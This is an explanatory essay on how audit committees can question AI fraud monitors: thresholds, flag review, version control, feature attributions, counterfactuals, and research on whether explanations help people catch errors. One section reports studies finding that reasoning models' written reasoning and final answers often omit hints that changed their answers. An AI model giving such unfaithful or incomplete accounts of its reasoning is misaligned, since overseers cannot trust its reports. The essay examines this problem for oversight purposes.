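The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes a hypothetical audit firm that builds a tool to find fraudulent journals, which are entries in a company's ledger. An AI model flags journals that are unusual compared with the rest. The firm recognises that if someone consistently posts transactions to unusual accounts, those journals may not stand out, so it adds a rule that flags odd combinations of accounts.

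A director can look for such weaknesses by asking management to name a fraud the monitor would not catch. Anyone who understands the monitor should be able to name several, so "we're not aware of any" is a bad sign. A tool's written limitations may be hard to find. The FRC found that only two of the six firms in the thematic review recorded them on their approval forms, while the others said they put them in training and guidance where relevant. If the approval form lists no limitations, the committee should ask for the user guide.

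The company may also have bought the monitor for a narrower purpose than the committee paper implies. Under the PCAOB's amended standard, an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each of them. In the PCAOB's example, software analyses purchasing records to show how much the company pays new suppliers, which helps the auditor identify risks. It also tests the payments by matching each one to an invoice and an approved order. If management bought a monitor to catch duplicate invoices, a clean result is evidence only about those, and the committee needs other evidence about bribes.

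### Who set the threshold, and how

The 10,790 flags are just over 1% of the payments. That figure reveals neither the monitor's error rates nor whether the threshold was sensible.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) shows how a firm might choose a threshold. The guidance covers language models and AI agents in audits, but its reasoning would also apply to a payments monitor. In one invented example, a language model reads a company's contracts for signs that revenue may have been recorded wrongly, such as refund terms or contingent payments. Another component turns these signs into a risk score, and the auditors test every contract that scores above the threshold. To set the threshold, the firm works out how much assurance it needs about revenue and how much its other checks will provide. The tool and the testing of flagged contracts must together provide the rest.

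Management should be able to give this kind of argument for its own threshold. "It's the vendor's default" doesn't qualify, because the vendor doesn't know what other checks the company makes. "It gives us as many flags as we can handle" doesn't qualify either.

In the same example, the people who approve the tool work out whether particular combinations of warning signs, some real and some made up, would exceed the threshold. Directors can do something similar without statistics by asking, for example, "Would the monitor flag a new supplier that sends a round-number invoice and shares a bank account with an employee?" If it wouldn't, management should be able to explain why.

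Fewer flags are not in themselves an improvement. In the FRC's journal example, the firm found that its new tool usually produced about as many flags as the old method, or fewer, but the FRC notes that this was not an aim.

Management may also have run the monitor more than once. When the PCAOB consulted on its amendments, two respondents asked how the rules would apply if an auditor modified an analysis after completing it. Such changes can be justified, for example to correct a mistake in the data. But if the first run produced 40,000 flags and somebody then raised the threshold, the committee should hear about both runs.

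### How people cleared the flags

"Found no material irregularity" is largely a claim about human judgment, because somebody had to decide that the 10,790 flags were harmless. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If two people did it in a month, they averaged less than two minutes per flag.

The relevant US rule, AS 2301.49, applies to a "test of details", in which the auditor checks individual items in an account, such as the date and amount of each payment. When the auditor picks out items to investigate further, the auditor should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls.

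If the company had overpaid by £200 on every flagged payment, no single error would matter to the accounts, but the total would be more than £2.1 million. Even a genuine payment can expose a weak control, for example if the same employee created the supplier and approved the payment. The committee should therefore ask how many irregularities of any size the investigators found, and what they had in common.

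Investigators do not always have to examine flags one by one. When several respondents asked the PCAOB whether auditors must test every flagged item or may take a sample, it declined to prescribe either, but said that auditors can sometimes deal with flags as a group. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, which the contracts allow and the company has accounted for correctly. Grouping may not be appropriate when the items are unrelated. If management says that investigators closed 4,000 flags together, the committee should ask what the flags had in common and how anyone confirmed it.

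Under PCAOB standards, inquiry alone does not give an auditor enough evidence for a conclusion. An investigator who closes a flag because the purchasing manager said the supplier was fine has only made an inquiry, and may have asked the wrong person.

PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who failed to evaluate flagged items properly, so the committee has reason to look at some closed flags itself. It could ask for ten case files, and it should choose them rather than let management do so. Ten are too few to estimate how often the investigators were wrong, but they will give a fair idea of how thorough the reviews were.

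### What the result means for the other 989,210 payments

AS 2301.50 is the closest US rule for the payments that the monitor left unflagged. An auditor who selects specific items for testing should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material error, alone or in combination with others. If so, the auditor should carry out further tests that address that risk.

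This rule applies only when the auditor has selected specific items, so whether it applies depends on how people describe the monitor's role. If the monitor selected 10,790 payments for people to test, the other 989,210 are remaining items, and the auditor needs a reason for not testing them. If the auditor treats the monitor's run as a test of all 1,000,000, there are no remaining items, but the automated test has to be good enough, either alone or combined with other work. People can easily switch between the two descriptions, claiming to have tested everything when asked about coverage and only to have targeted the riskiest payments when asked about accuracy. The committee should ask management to choose one description.

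Some respondents wanted the PCAOB to say whether an auditor needs to do anything more when software has analysed an entire population and flagged nothing. The PCAOB declined, saying that circumstances vary too much. It gave the example of software that uses a company's own records to match the quantities invoiced to the quantities shipped. The auditor may still need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts, because someone who invents a sale can also invent a matching shipping record.

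In its 2026 guidance, the FRC warns that an AI procedure may cover a whole population but give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional audit work. The difference may be impossible to quantify, so auditors have to use judgement. The FRC doesn't require the new procedure to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, provided that the firm doesn't overstate what it shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards. A committee can likewise check whether its own paper overstates the evidence. "The system compared all 1,000,000 payments with our supplier list and investigators followed up 10,790" is a more modest claim than "no material irregularity", and may be all that the evidence supports.

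### Learning about unflagged items from flagged ones

The FRC's invented journal example shows how investigators can discover a problem among items that the monitor passed. Auditors run their tool on a listed retailer's journals, and it flags some because their values are uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The auditors check the values and find them correct.

Although the auditors could have closed these flags as false positives, their firm's method requires them to understand why it was reasonable for the model to flag each item as unusual. If the correct values are the uncommon ones, the journals that looked normal may be wrong. The auditors therefore examine the unflagged journals with the same description and find that somebody had given them the wrong description. The transactions were genuine, and nobody had committed fraud. The auditors record how they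 reached this conclusion and why they believe the mislabelling went no further.

Suppose the retailer posts 500 journals labelled "store rent" on the last day of the month, 20 for about £40,000 and 480 for about £300 (these figures are illustrative, not the FRC's). The model flags the 20 because they differ from the majority. But £40,000 is a normal rent for these shops, and the other 480 are mislabelled cleaning bills.

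An audit committee could ask whether the flagged payments that proved harmless had anything in common, and whether anyone then looked at unflagged payments of the same kind. To answer, investigators need to know which features of a payment raised its score. Methods such as SHAP can estimate this. The FRC invented the example to illustrate good judgement, so it does not show how often auditors find errors this way. The method also has to start from a flagged payment, and a fraud may not resemble any of those.

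### Three ways for the conclusion to be wrong

The FRC's 2026 guidance divides the risks that AI tools pose to audit quality into three categories. These categories are useful to a committee because each calls for a different remedy.

The first is deficient output, where the tool's result is itself faulty. The cause may be the system, such as a language model that leaves out an important clause or invents one, or the input, such as an out-of-date document. Errors can also arise between components, when one makes a small mistake that grows as others process it. The payments monitor would produce deficient output if its file lacked a subsidiary's ledger. Better data or a better tool would help.

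Misuse of output occurs when the result is sound but people misread it. The FRC imagines an auditor who uses a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, mistakes the result for a complete summary of the contracts, and so never looks for other obligations. A finance director makes a similar mistake by taking "not flagged" to mean "checked and found sound". In its contract example, the FRC lists the danger that auditors will believe they have no responsibilities for the contracts the tool did not select. Training and a more carefully worded committee paper would help more than a more accurate tool. Greater accuracy won't stop people misreading the result, and might make the problem worse by encouraging them to rely on the tool.

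The FRC calls the remaining category non-compliant methodology. Here the tool works and people use it as instructed, but the instructions fall short of auditing standards. A company has an equivalent problem if its procedures require no other checks on suppliers once the monitor has run. A review of whether staff followed the procedures will not find this problem, so somebody also has to ask whether the procedures are adequate.

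### Which version ran, and who tested it

A test is good evidence only about the version tested. If the vendor updated the model in August, effectively two different monitors may have checked the payments before and after the update, and the total of 10,790 flags doesn't separate their results.

The firm in the journal example trains its deep-learning version of the tool separately on each client's data and freezes it before use, so that it stops learning. Its audit software lets staff open only the latest approved version. If a firm has no such control, the FRC suggests recording the version number on the audit file so that a reader can check it against a central list of approved versions. The file should also record any changes the audit team made to the tool's settings. Some vendors update their tools continuously without version numbers. The audit firm should then document how it makes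 sure the tool remains suitable. A firm's statement that it always uses the latest version is therefore not very reassuring, because that version may be untested.

Audit firms use the term "certification" for testing and approving a tool. The FRC found in its thematic review that all six firms had a certification process, which included testing whether the tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. Some firms had no formal written policy, and some older tools had never been certified. The firms usually recertified a tool after a change, but they tended to rely on the tool's owner to notice when a change was big enough to require it. Two firms made owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years.

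The firms' processes did not fully cover risks particular to AI, such as biased results or unsuitable training data, although the firms were planning changes. The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, so the processes may have improved since. Its 2026 guidance suggests recertifying a tool after a significant update, before using it for a materially different purpose, or when it performs badly. It also advises testing unusual cases as well as typical ones, because it is hard to predict where an opaque system will do poorly.

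In the US, a separate standard, QC 1000, covers how audit firms manage the quality of their work, including their technology. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, along with amendments that the SEC still has to approve. The PCAOB says the amendments are meant to reduce compliance costs without compromising its mission to protect investors.

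The thematic review found that none of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality after certifying them. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. Such a firm can show that a tool did what its designers intended, but not that auditors who use it miss fewer errors. An audit committee should ask its audit partner what tests the tool passed and what errors the firm knows it has missed since.

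## Asking for an explanation and judging what it shows

A bank reconciliation can show whether the file was complete, and a version log can show which model ran, but neither explains why the monitor flagged one payment and passed the next. If a director asks why, management may offer a description of the tool, a feature attribution, a counterfactual, some similar past cases, a model simple enough to read, or a language model's written reasoning. Each answers a different question, so a director who just asks "why?" can easily get a good answer to a question she didn't mean to ask.

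The most basic explanation is a description of the tool, written by whoever built or bought it. In its 2025 guidance, the FRC expects an audit firm's description to cover the tool's purpose, what it does at a conceptual level, and broadly what kind of technology it uses. It expects the same for vendor tools, so a vendor's refusal to share this information is a poor excuse for not having a description. A committee can check the claims in its own paper against the description. But the description would be the same whether the monitor worked well or badly, and it doesn't show why the monitor raised a particular flag.

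### Feature attribution

A feature attribution divides a score among the input features. Suppose an average payment scores 20 and a payment to a new supplier scores 82. An attribution might credit 35 of the extra 62 points to a bank account shared with an employee, 20 to the age of the supplier's account, and 7 to the payment being a round amount.

The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a way of sharing a joint profit among partners that comes from game theory. The calculation starts from a reference payment and changes its features, one at a time, to those of the payment being explained. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score at its turn. That credit can depend on the order of the changes, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Twenty features have more than two quintillion possible orders. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions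 made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) explains that SHAP therefore works from a sample of the orders.

Suppose a monitor scores a payment 1 if it is both large and made at a weekend, and 0 otherwise, and flags any payment that scores 1. It flags a large payment made on a Sunday. The reference for comparison is a small weekday payment, which scores 0. If the calculation changes the size first, the score stays at 0, so size gets no credit. Changing the day then raises the score to 1, so the day gets all the credit. If the calculation changes the day first, size gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.5.

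Either making the payment smaller or making it on a weekday would have cleared the flag completely, but a director who sees "size 0.5, weekend 0.5" might think a smaller payment would have been only half as suspicious.

A second monitor flags a payment if it is large or made at a weekend, or both. The attribution for the Sunday payment is the same as with the first monitor, but neither reducing the amount nor moving the payment to a weekday would clear the flag on its own.

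| Monitor flags a payment if it is | Order of changes | Credit to size | Credit to weekend | What clears the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large **and** at a weekend | Size, then day | 0 | 1 | |
| | Day, then size | 1 | 0 | |
| | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | Changing either one |
| Large **or** at a weekend | Size, then day | 1 | 0 | |
| | Day, then size | 0 | 1 | |
| | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | Changing both |

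The two monitors produce identical attributions but opposite answers about what would have cleared the flag, so overseers cannot use attribution to tell what would change the result.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who use a similar pair of rules, also show that the feature with the largest weight may have no effect on the decision. In their example, an item scores 22 against a threshold of 1. SHAP gives one feature 10 of the 22 points and the other two 6 each. The 10-point feature adds to the score only when another feature has already brought the score to the threshold. Without the 10-point feature, the item would score 2 and still be flagged. The problem arises because SHAP normally explains the score, while the flag depends only on whether the score reaches the threshold. Analysts can apply SHAP to the flag instead, which fixes this problem but not the one in the table.

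An attribution also depends on the reference used for comparison. If an analyst compares the Sunday payment with a large weekday payment, the first monitor's attribution becomes 0 for size and 1 for the weekend, although neither the payment nor the monitor has changed. A director who sees an attribution should therefore ask what reference was used.

Attribution still helps investigators decide where to start. In the FRC's journal example, the attribution led the auditors to the mislabelled entries. Attribution can also reveal that a monitor relies on something it shouldn't, such as an employee's nationality.

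### Counterfactual explanations

Overseers can find out directly what would have cleared a flag by asking for a counterfactual explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define this as a set of features where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. For the first monitor in the table, changing either the size or the day of the Sunday payment would have cleared the flag, so each is a counterfactual explanation. For the second, both would have had to change, so the only counterfactual explanation is the two together. Counterfactual explanations therefore distinguish the two monitors, which attribution could not do.

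To produce such an explanation, software changes the inputs, reruns the system and checks whether the decision changes. Nobody has to understand the model or even see it. But the analyst must choose the replacement values, such as the average payment or the usual payment to that supplier, and the right choice depends on who is asking. The three authors suggest that an average may be enough for a manager who wants to know why the system refused a loan. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan would learn more from a comparison with similar people who got one.

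A single flag often has several counterfactual explanations. In one published example, a system flags a card transaction at a casino abroad. It would not have flagged the transaction if it had not been abroad, or if it had not been at a casino. Both explanations are true, so whoever writes the committee paper can choose the less embarrassing one. The committee should therefore ask for all the short explanations.

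Counterfactuals describe how the monitor behaves. If a Monday date would have cleared the flag, the payment could still be dishonest, and a fraudster who learned this would know which day to use. Counterfactuals are also less helpful for payments that the monitor passed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues concentrate on decisions to act, because the explanation for doing nothing is usually that there wasn't enough evidence to act. That explanation is little help to an audit committee worried about the payments nobody looked at. The committee can learn more from a fraud that was discovered some other way, by asking what would have had to be different for the monitor to flag it. For example, if the monitor would have flagged the payment had it been £50,000 larger, the committee has learned something about the threshold.

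### When attribution methods disagree

SHAP is one of many attribution methods, which often give different explanations of the same score. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six of them to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, change the inputs and record what happens to the output. The other four use the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly.

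The criminal records had only seven features, so agreement should have been fairly easy. Yet for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, however, SHAP and LIME shared about 95% of their top features. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features, so explanations of a payments monitor that uses forty may conflict more.

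Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they calculate different things. LIME fits a simple model to the system's outputs for payments similar to the flagged one, while SHAP averages each factor's effect over the different orders in which the factors could be added. A statement such as "the main reason for this flag was the supplier's age" therefore depends partly on which method the analyst chose.

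Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. The often-quoted finding that 86% of practitioners settle them arbitrarily or don't know how to comes from a separate study of only 14 people. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring which explanation matched the model better. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but it is enough to justify asking management how its own analysts choose.

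*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting the developer can control. This would make reports more consistent, but if a vendor has trained its model to make two methods agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. Most committees need only ask which method produced the chart and whether a second one gives the same top three features. If it doesn't, the chart is a lead for investigators and shouldn't be presented as a finding.

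### Similar past cases and readable models

Management may instead show the committee some earlier payments that resemble the flagged one, which software finds by measuring how close their features are. If investigators looked into five similar payments and found that three went to fictitious suppliers, that is a good reason to investigate the flagged one. The comparison is easy to follow, but it depends on what the software treats as similar and on whether the investigators were right about the earlier payments. It also doesn't show how the monitor reached its score, unless the monitor works by comparing payments with stored examples, as some models do.

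A readable model needs no separate explanation. For example, a scorecard might add 40 points if a supplier shares a bank account with an employee, add 25 if the supplier's account is less than a month old, and flag any payment that reaches 60. A director can work out how it would treat any payment, including one it didn't flag. She can also see what it ignores. If the scorecard doesn't include who approved the payment, it can't detect a manager who approves his own suppliers.

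The scorecard does not show whether 40 points is a sensible number or how much fraud it catches. Even a readable type of model can become too large to read, such as a decision tree with 3,000 branches. And Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a system may combine several models, so its final decision may be hard to explain even if one of them is readable.

### A language model's written reasoning

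A language model's written reasons are the most appealing kind of explanation for a director. Many models now write a step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before answering. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC suggests including this text with a tool's output so that auditors are less likely to misinterpret the result.

Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It doesn't always do so. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common failures: giving reasons that played no part in the answer and leaving out something that did. The second is easier to test for. Researchers ask a model a set of questions, ask them again with hints that point to wrong answers, and pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint very likely caused the switch, so faithful reasoning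 should mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not reliably better.

The reasoning mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a leaked answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The last two are a concern for anyone who uses a language model to read staff emails, because a note in the file that the legal department saw no problem, or that the monitor cleared the same thread last year, could change the result without appearing in the reasons.

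The rates depend heavily on the marking procedure. Young's main judge was another language model. A second procedure, which searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young did not check either against human markers. The wording of the hints probably matters too, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test but only 39% in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, whose hints were less explicit. It is therefore safer to conclude that models often leave out real influences than to quote any particular rate. The tests also used exam questions, and the rates may not carry over to emails or to the strongest commercial models.

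Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is what a user would normally read. By a rough keyword count, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same dataset, finds that the two texts diverge in this way in 55.4% of cases. A committee that reads only the final answer may be reading the less honest of the two accounts, so it should ask for the full reasoning if the vendor provides it.

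Reasoning models are at least better than their predecessors at disclosing what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue that had changed its answer in up to 59% of cases, depending on the cue, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, did so in at most 7%. There was one cue that neither model ever mentioned.

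Mentioning an influence is only part of being faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions. The reasoning should be sufficient to determine the answer, complete in capturing everything in the question that affected the answer, and necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. If it isn't necessary, the model may have reached the answer directly from the question, without using the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows. It reports that the result varies with task difficulty, so a vendor's demonstration on easy emails may not be a good guide to difficult ones.

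Researchers are also trying to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal activity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate that activity into words at each step and train a classifier to recognise when the reasoning goes wrong. They report that the method works across datasets and models. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its monitor from a vendor is unlikely to have.

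Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. If the text says that the model flagged an email because the sender's name looked foreign, the company has a serious problem and should act on it. A respectable reason is much weaker evidence that the model decided properly, because a model can produce one regardless of what drove its answer.

Written reasons are most useful when a person can check them without trusting the model. In one of the FRC's invented examples, a tool that summarises board minutes divides them into numbered passages and has to cite a passage for everything it includes. If an email monitor did the same, a director could read the cited sentence and decide whether it looks like an agreement hidden from the auditors. The sentence is enough to judge whether the email is suspicious, which is mostly what the committee wants to know, although the citation doesn't prove that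 this sentence caused the flag.

### The FRC's standard of "appropriate" explainability

The FRC's 2025 guidance says that an AI tool should be "appropriately explainable" and that the right level depends on what the tool is for. It defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, and it doesn't ask audit firms for a faithful account of the model's inner workings. For neural networks, it accepts explanations that are approximate, or that software constructs after the event, provided they show how inputs influence outputs, as those from SHAP and LIME do.

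The firm in the journal example applies the standard by starting from the auditors' next task, which is to investigate each flagged journal in a way that suits the reason for the flag. To do this, the auditors need to know which features made the journal look unusual, so the firm adds an attribution method to identify them. The firm doesn't try to explain how the neural network represents a journal internally, because the auditors don't need to know that.

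A firm has to document how its tool is appropriately explainable, which is sensible, but the guidance sets no minimum. If a vendor withholds information about the design, the firm may have to judge from whatever it can obtain. The EU's AI Act is no more specific. Verma and colleagues note that it prescribes no technique for achieving explainability in audits. The claim "Our tool meets the FRC's expectations on explainability" could therefore mean very little, so a committee should ask what the explanation allows somebody to do that they couldn't do without it.

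Under the FRC's 2026 guidance, a firm that can't evaluate a component's logic, or get outside assurance about it, may still use the component but may need to test it more. On this view, testing can partly make up for a lack of explanation, though people disagree about whether it should when the stakes are high.

### Readable models or tested accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes settings perpetuates bad practice. She thinks companies should stop doing it and developers should build models that people can interpret from the start. One reason is that an explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model. If a simple explanation matched the monitor on every payment, the company could use the explanation as its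 monitor. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some payments, and the committee won't know which.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This rule would probably exclude nearly all black boxes from such decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a black box is ever necessary for them, and says most people never try to build an alternative. It also counts proprietary models as black boxes, so a vendor's secret scorecard would fail Rudin's rule however simple it was.

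For tables of data, readable models may often be no less accurate than other models, contrary to the usual objection. The disagreement study by Krishna and colleagues provides a small test, made more useful because the researchers weren't trying to settle this question. On criminal records, logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, was right 84% of the time, the same as a neural network. On loan applications, it was right 74% of the time and the network 70%, though with only 200 test cases the difference could be luck. Supplier payments are also a table of data, but emails aren't, and a readable model would probably do much worse than a language model at noticing a veiled reference to a bribe.

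London (2019) makes the best-known case for the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, which points out that doctors often can't explain their own decisions or why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked, and they still can't fully explain lithium. Some treatments backed by persuasive theories turned out to be wrong. *The Deception of Certainty* summarises his view as being that careful empirical findings are more reliable than the theories that claim to explain them. He therefore wants developers to prove that a system is accurate and reliable before anyone worries about explaining it. According to *Diffused responsibility*, he also thinks that interpretability can sometimes deceive or do harm.

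London's critics mostly accept that accuracy matters but deny that it is enough. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a decision give patients less effective and less respectful care, even if the system is reliable. He would allow black boxes for patients in desperate need, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when a system allocates scarce medical resources, fairness to the people affected requires an explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, also defend interpretable systems, against the charge that preferring them could cost lives. And *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with Rudin's side, on the grounds that even an approximate explanation can help doctors to understand a system and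 justify their decisions. (Whether explanations really help people catch a system's mistakes is an empirical question with mixed evidence.)

The fairness argument applies to some monitors far more than others. If a company suspends an employee because of a flag, the employee deserves a reason and may have a legal right to one, while a supplier whose invoice is held for two days pending a phone call has a much weaker claim. Chan's co-pilot exception fits flagged payments quite well, because an investigator can confirm each one, but it doesn't cover payments the monitor passed and nobody checked.

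London's argument is strong when someone has tested the system's accuracy, but most payments monitors haven't been adequately tested. A drug trial follows all its patients, including those who didn't get the drug, whereas the manufacturer hasn't measured how much fraud its monitor misses. Until it does, management can't use London's argument to tell directors that the monitor needs no explanation, because management doesn't know whether the monitor is accurate.

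For ledgers and payments, Rudin's rule is a good default. The committee can ask management to build a readable model on the same data and report how much less accurate it is than the opaque one. If the difference is very small, management needs another reason to keep the opaque monitor, such as the risk that a fraudster who gets hold of the scorecard will know how to stay under 60 points. For emails and contracts, where a readable model is unlikely to be good enough, the committee will have to rely more on testing and on reasons it can check against the documents.

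### Which explanation to request

| The overseer's question | What to request | What to ask about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is this monitor meant to catch? | A description of the tool | "Which of our main risks is it not designed for?" |
| Which features raised this payment's score? | A feature attribution | "Compared with what, and does a second method agree?" |
| What would have cleared this flag? | All the short counterfactual explanations | "How easily could a fraudster make that change?" |
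| Have we seen anything like this before? | Similar past cases, with their outcomes | "How did investigators confirm those outcomes?" |
| How would the monitor treat any payment we can think of? | A readable model | "If we don't have one, did anyone try to build it?" |
| What is suspicious about this email? | Written reasons that cite passages | "Does the passage support the reason?" |
| Did something improper influence the language model? | The full chain of thought, and a second run without the suspected influence | "Did the result change?" |
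| How many faulty payments did the monitor miss? | A test, because no explanation can answer this | "Who chose the test cases?" |

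## Whether explanations help people notice a system's mistakes

An overseer needs an explanation mainly to spot a wrong conclusion. Researchers test whether explanations help with this by giving people advice from a system that is sometimes wrong, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they accept the bad advice. The best-known experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used models much weaker than today's, and the participants were mostly members of the public working online for a few dollars. In these experiments, explanations often failed to help and sometimes made people worse at catching errors, but they helped when they made an answer quick to check.

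### Seeing inside the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that people who could see a model's workings caught fewer of its errors. In their four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the model's estimate. The estimates were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

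The model priced ordinary apartments fairly well, but it badly overpriced one that the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights could have worked out why, yet their own estimates were closer to the wrong price than those of people who hadn't seen them. The effect was modest, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in a repeat with prices scaled down to typical American levels (both figures are converted from the published test statistics).

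The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved estimates away from the wrong price by about a third of a standard deviation, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. A payments monitor could show a similar warning on any payment unlike those used to build it, though someone would need to design a separate check to find such payments.

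Readable models still have an advantage for overseers. People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were the best at predicting its output, and a director needs that skill to work out which frauds a monitor would miss. The researchers could design such a misleading apartment because they could read the model. Transparency therefore seems to help people look for a model's weaknesses in advance more than it helps them judge cases one at a time.

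### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of individual AI answers. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate, so an explanation that led people to accept every answer would have looked like an improvement.

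Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from a review. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

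These averages combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were so obvious that they had learned to ignore it.

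Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. A person wrote all the explanations for the law questions and some of those for the reviews. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw one version of the human-written explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group that saw the explanations was not significantly more accurate. Directors' opinions of whether an explanation helped them are therefore poor evidence of whether it improved their judgments.

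The riskiest explanations for an audit committee may be the reassuring ones. "The monitor passed this supplier because the account is eight years old and the amounts are regular" would sound sensible even if a purchasing manager had been stealing through that account for all eight years.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

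In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the route was highlighted. (The estimated effect was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. This doesn't convert simply into a percentage.) Following a highlighted line is much faster than solving a maze that large. When people got the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), they accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation.

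In a small exploratory study, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The result suggests that people will reject bad advice if they can see that it is bad, although errors in business advice are rarely as easy to see as a line crossing a wall.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this into a theory that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and it never clearly helped people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone. In the other five, the explanation did allow verification, and the combination outperformed both. One of the 24 results came from a study of fraud detection that used a form of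 feature attribution.

A perfect split like this is somewhat suspect, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The maze studies are better evidence for the theory, because the researchers varied how hard the explanation was to check.

If the theory is right, an investigator assessing a single flag should worry less about whether an explanation faithfully describes the model than about whether it points to something they can look up. For example, "This supplier and employee 4417 have the same account number" takes a minute to check, while "Shared bank account: 35 points" is hard to verify. A committee can ask management to make sure that every flag comes with a specific record the investigator can check.

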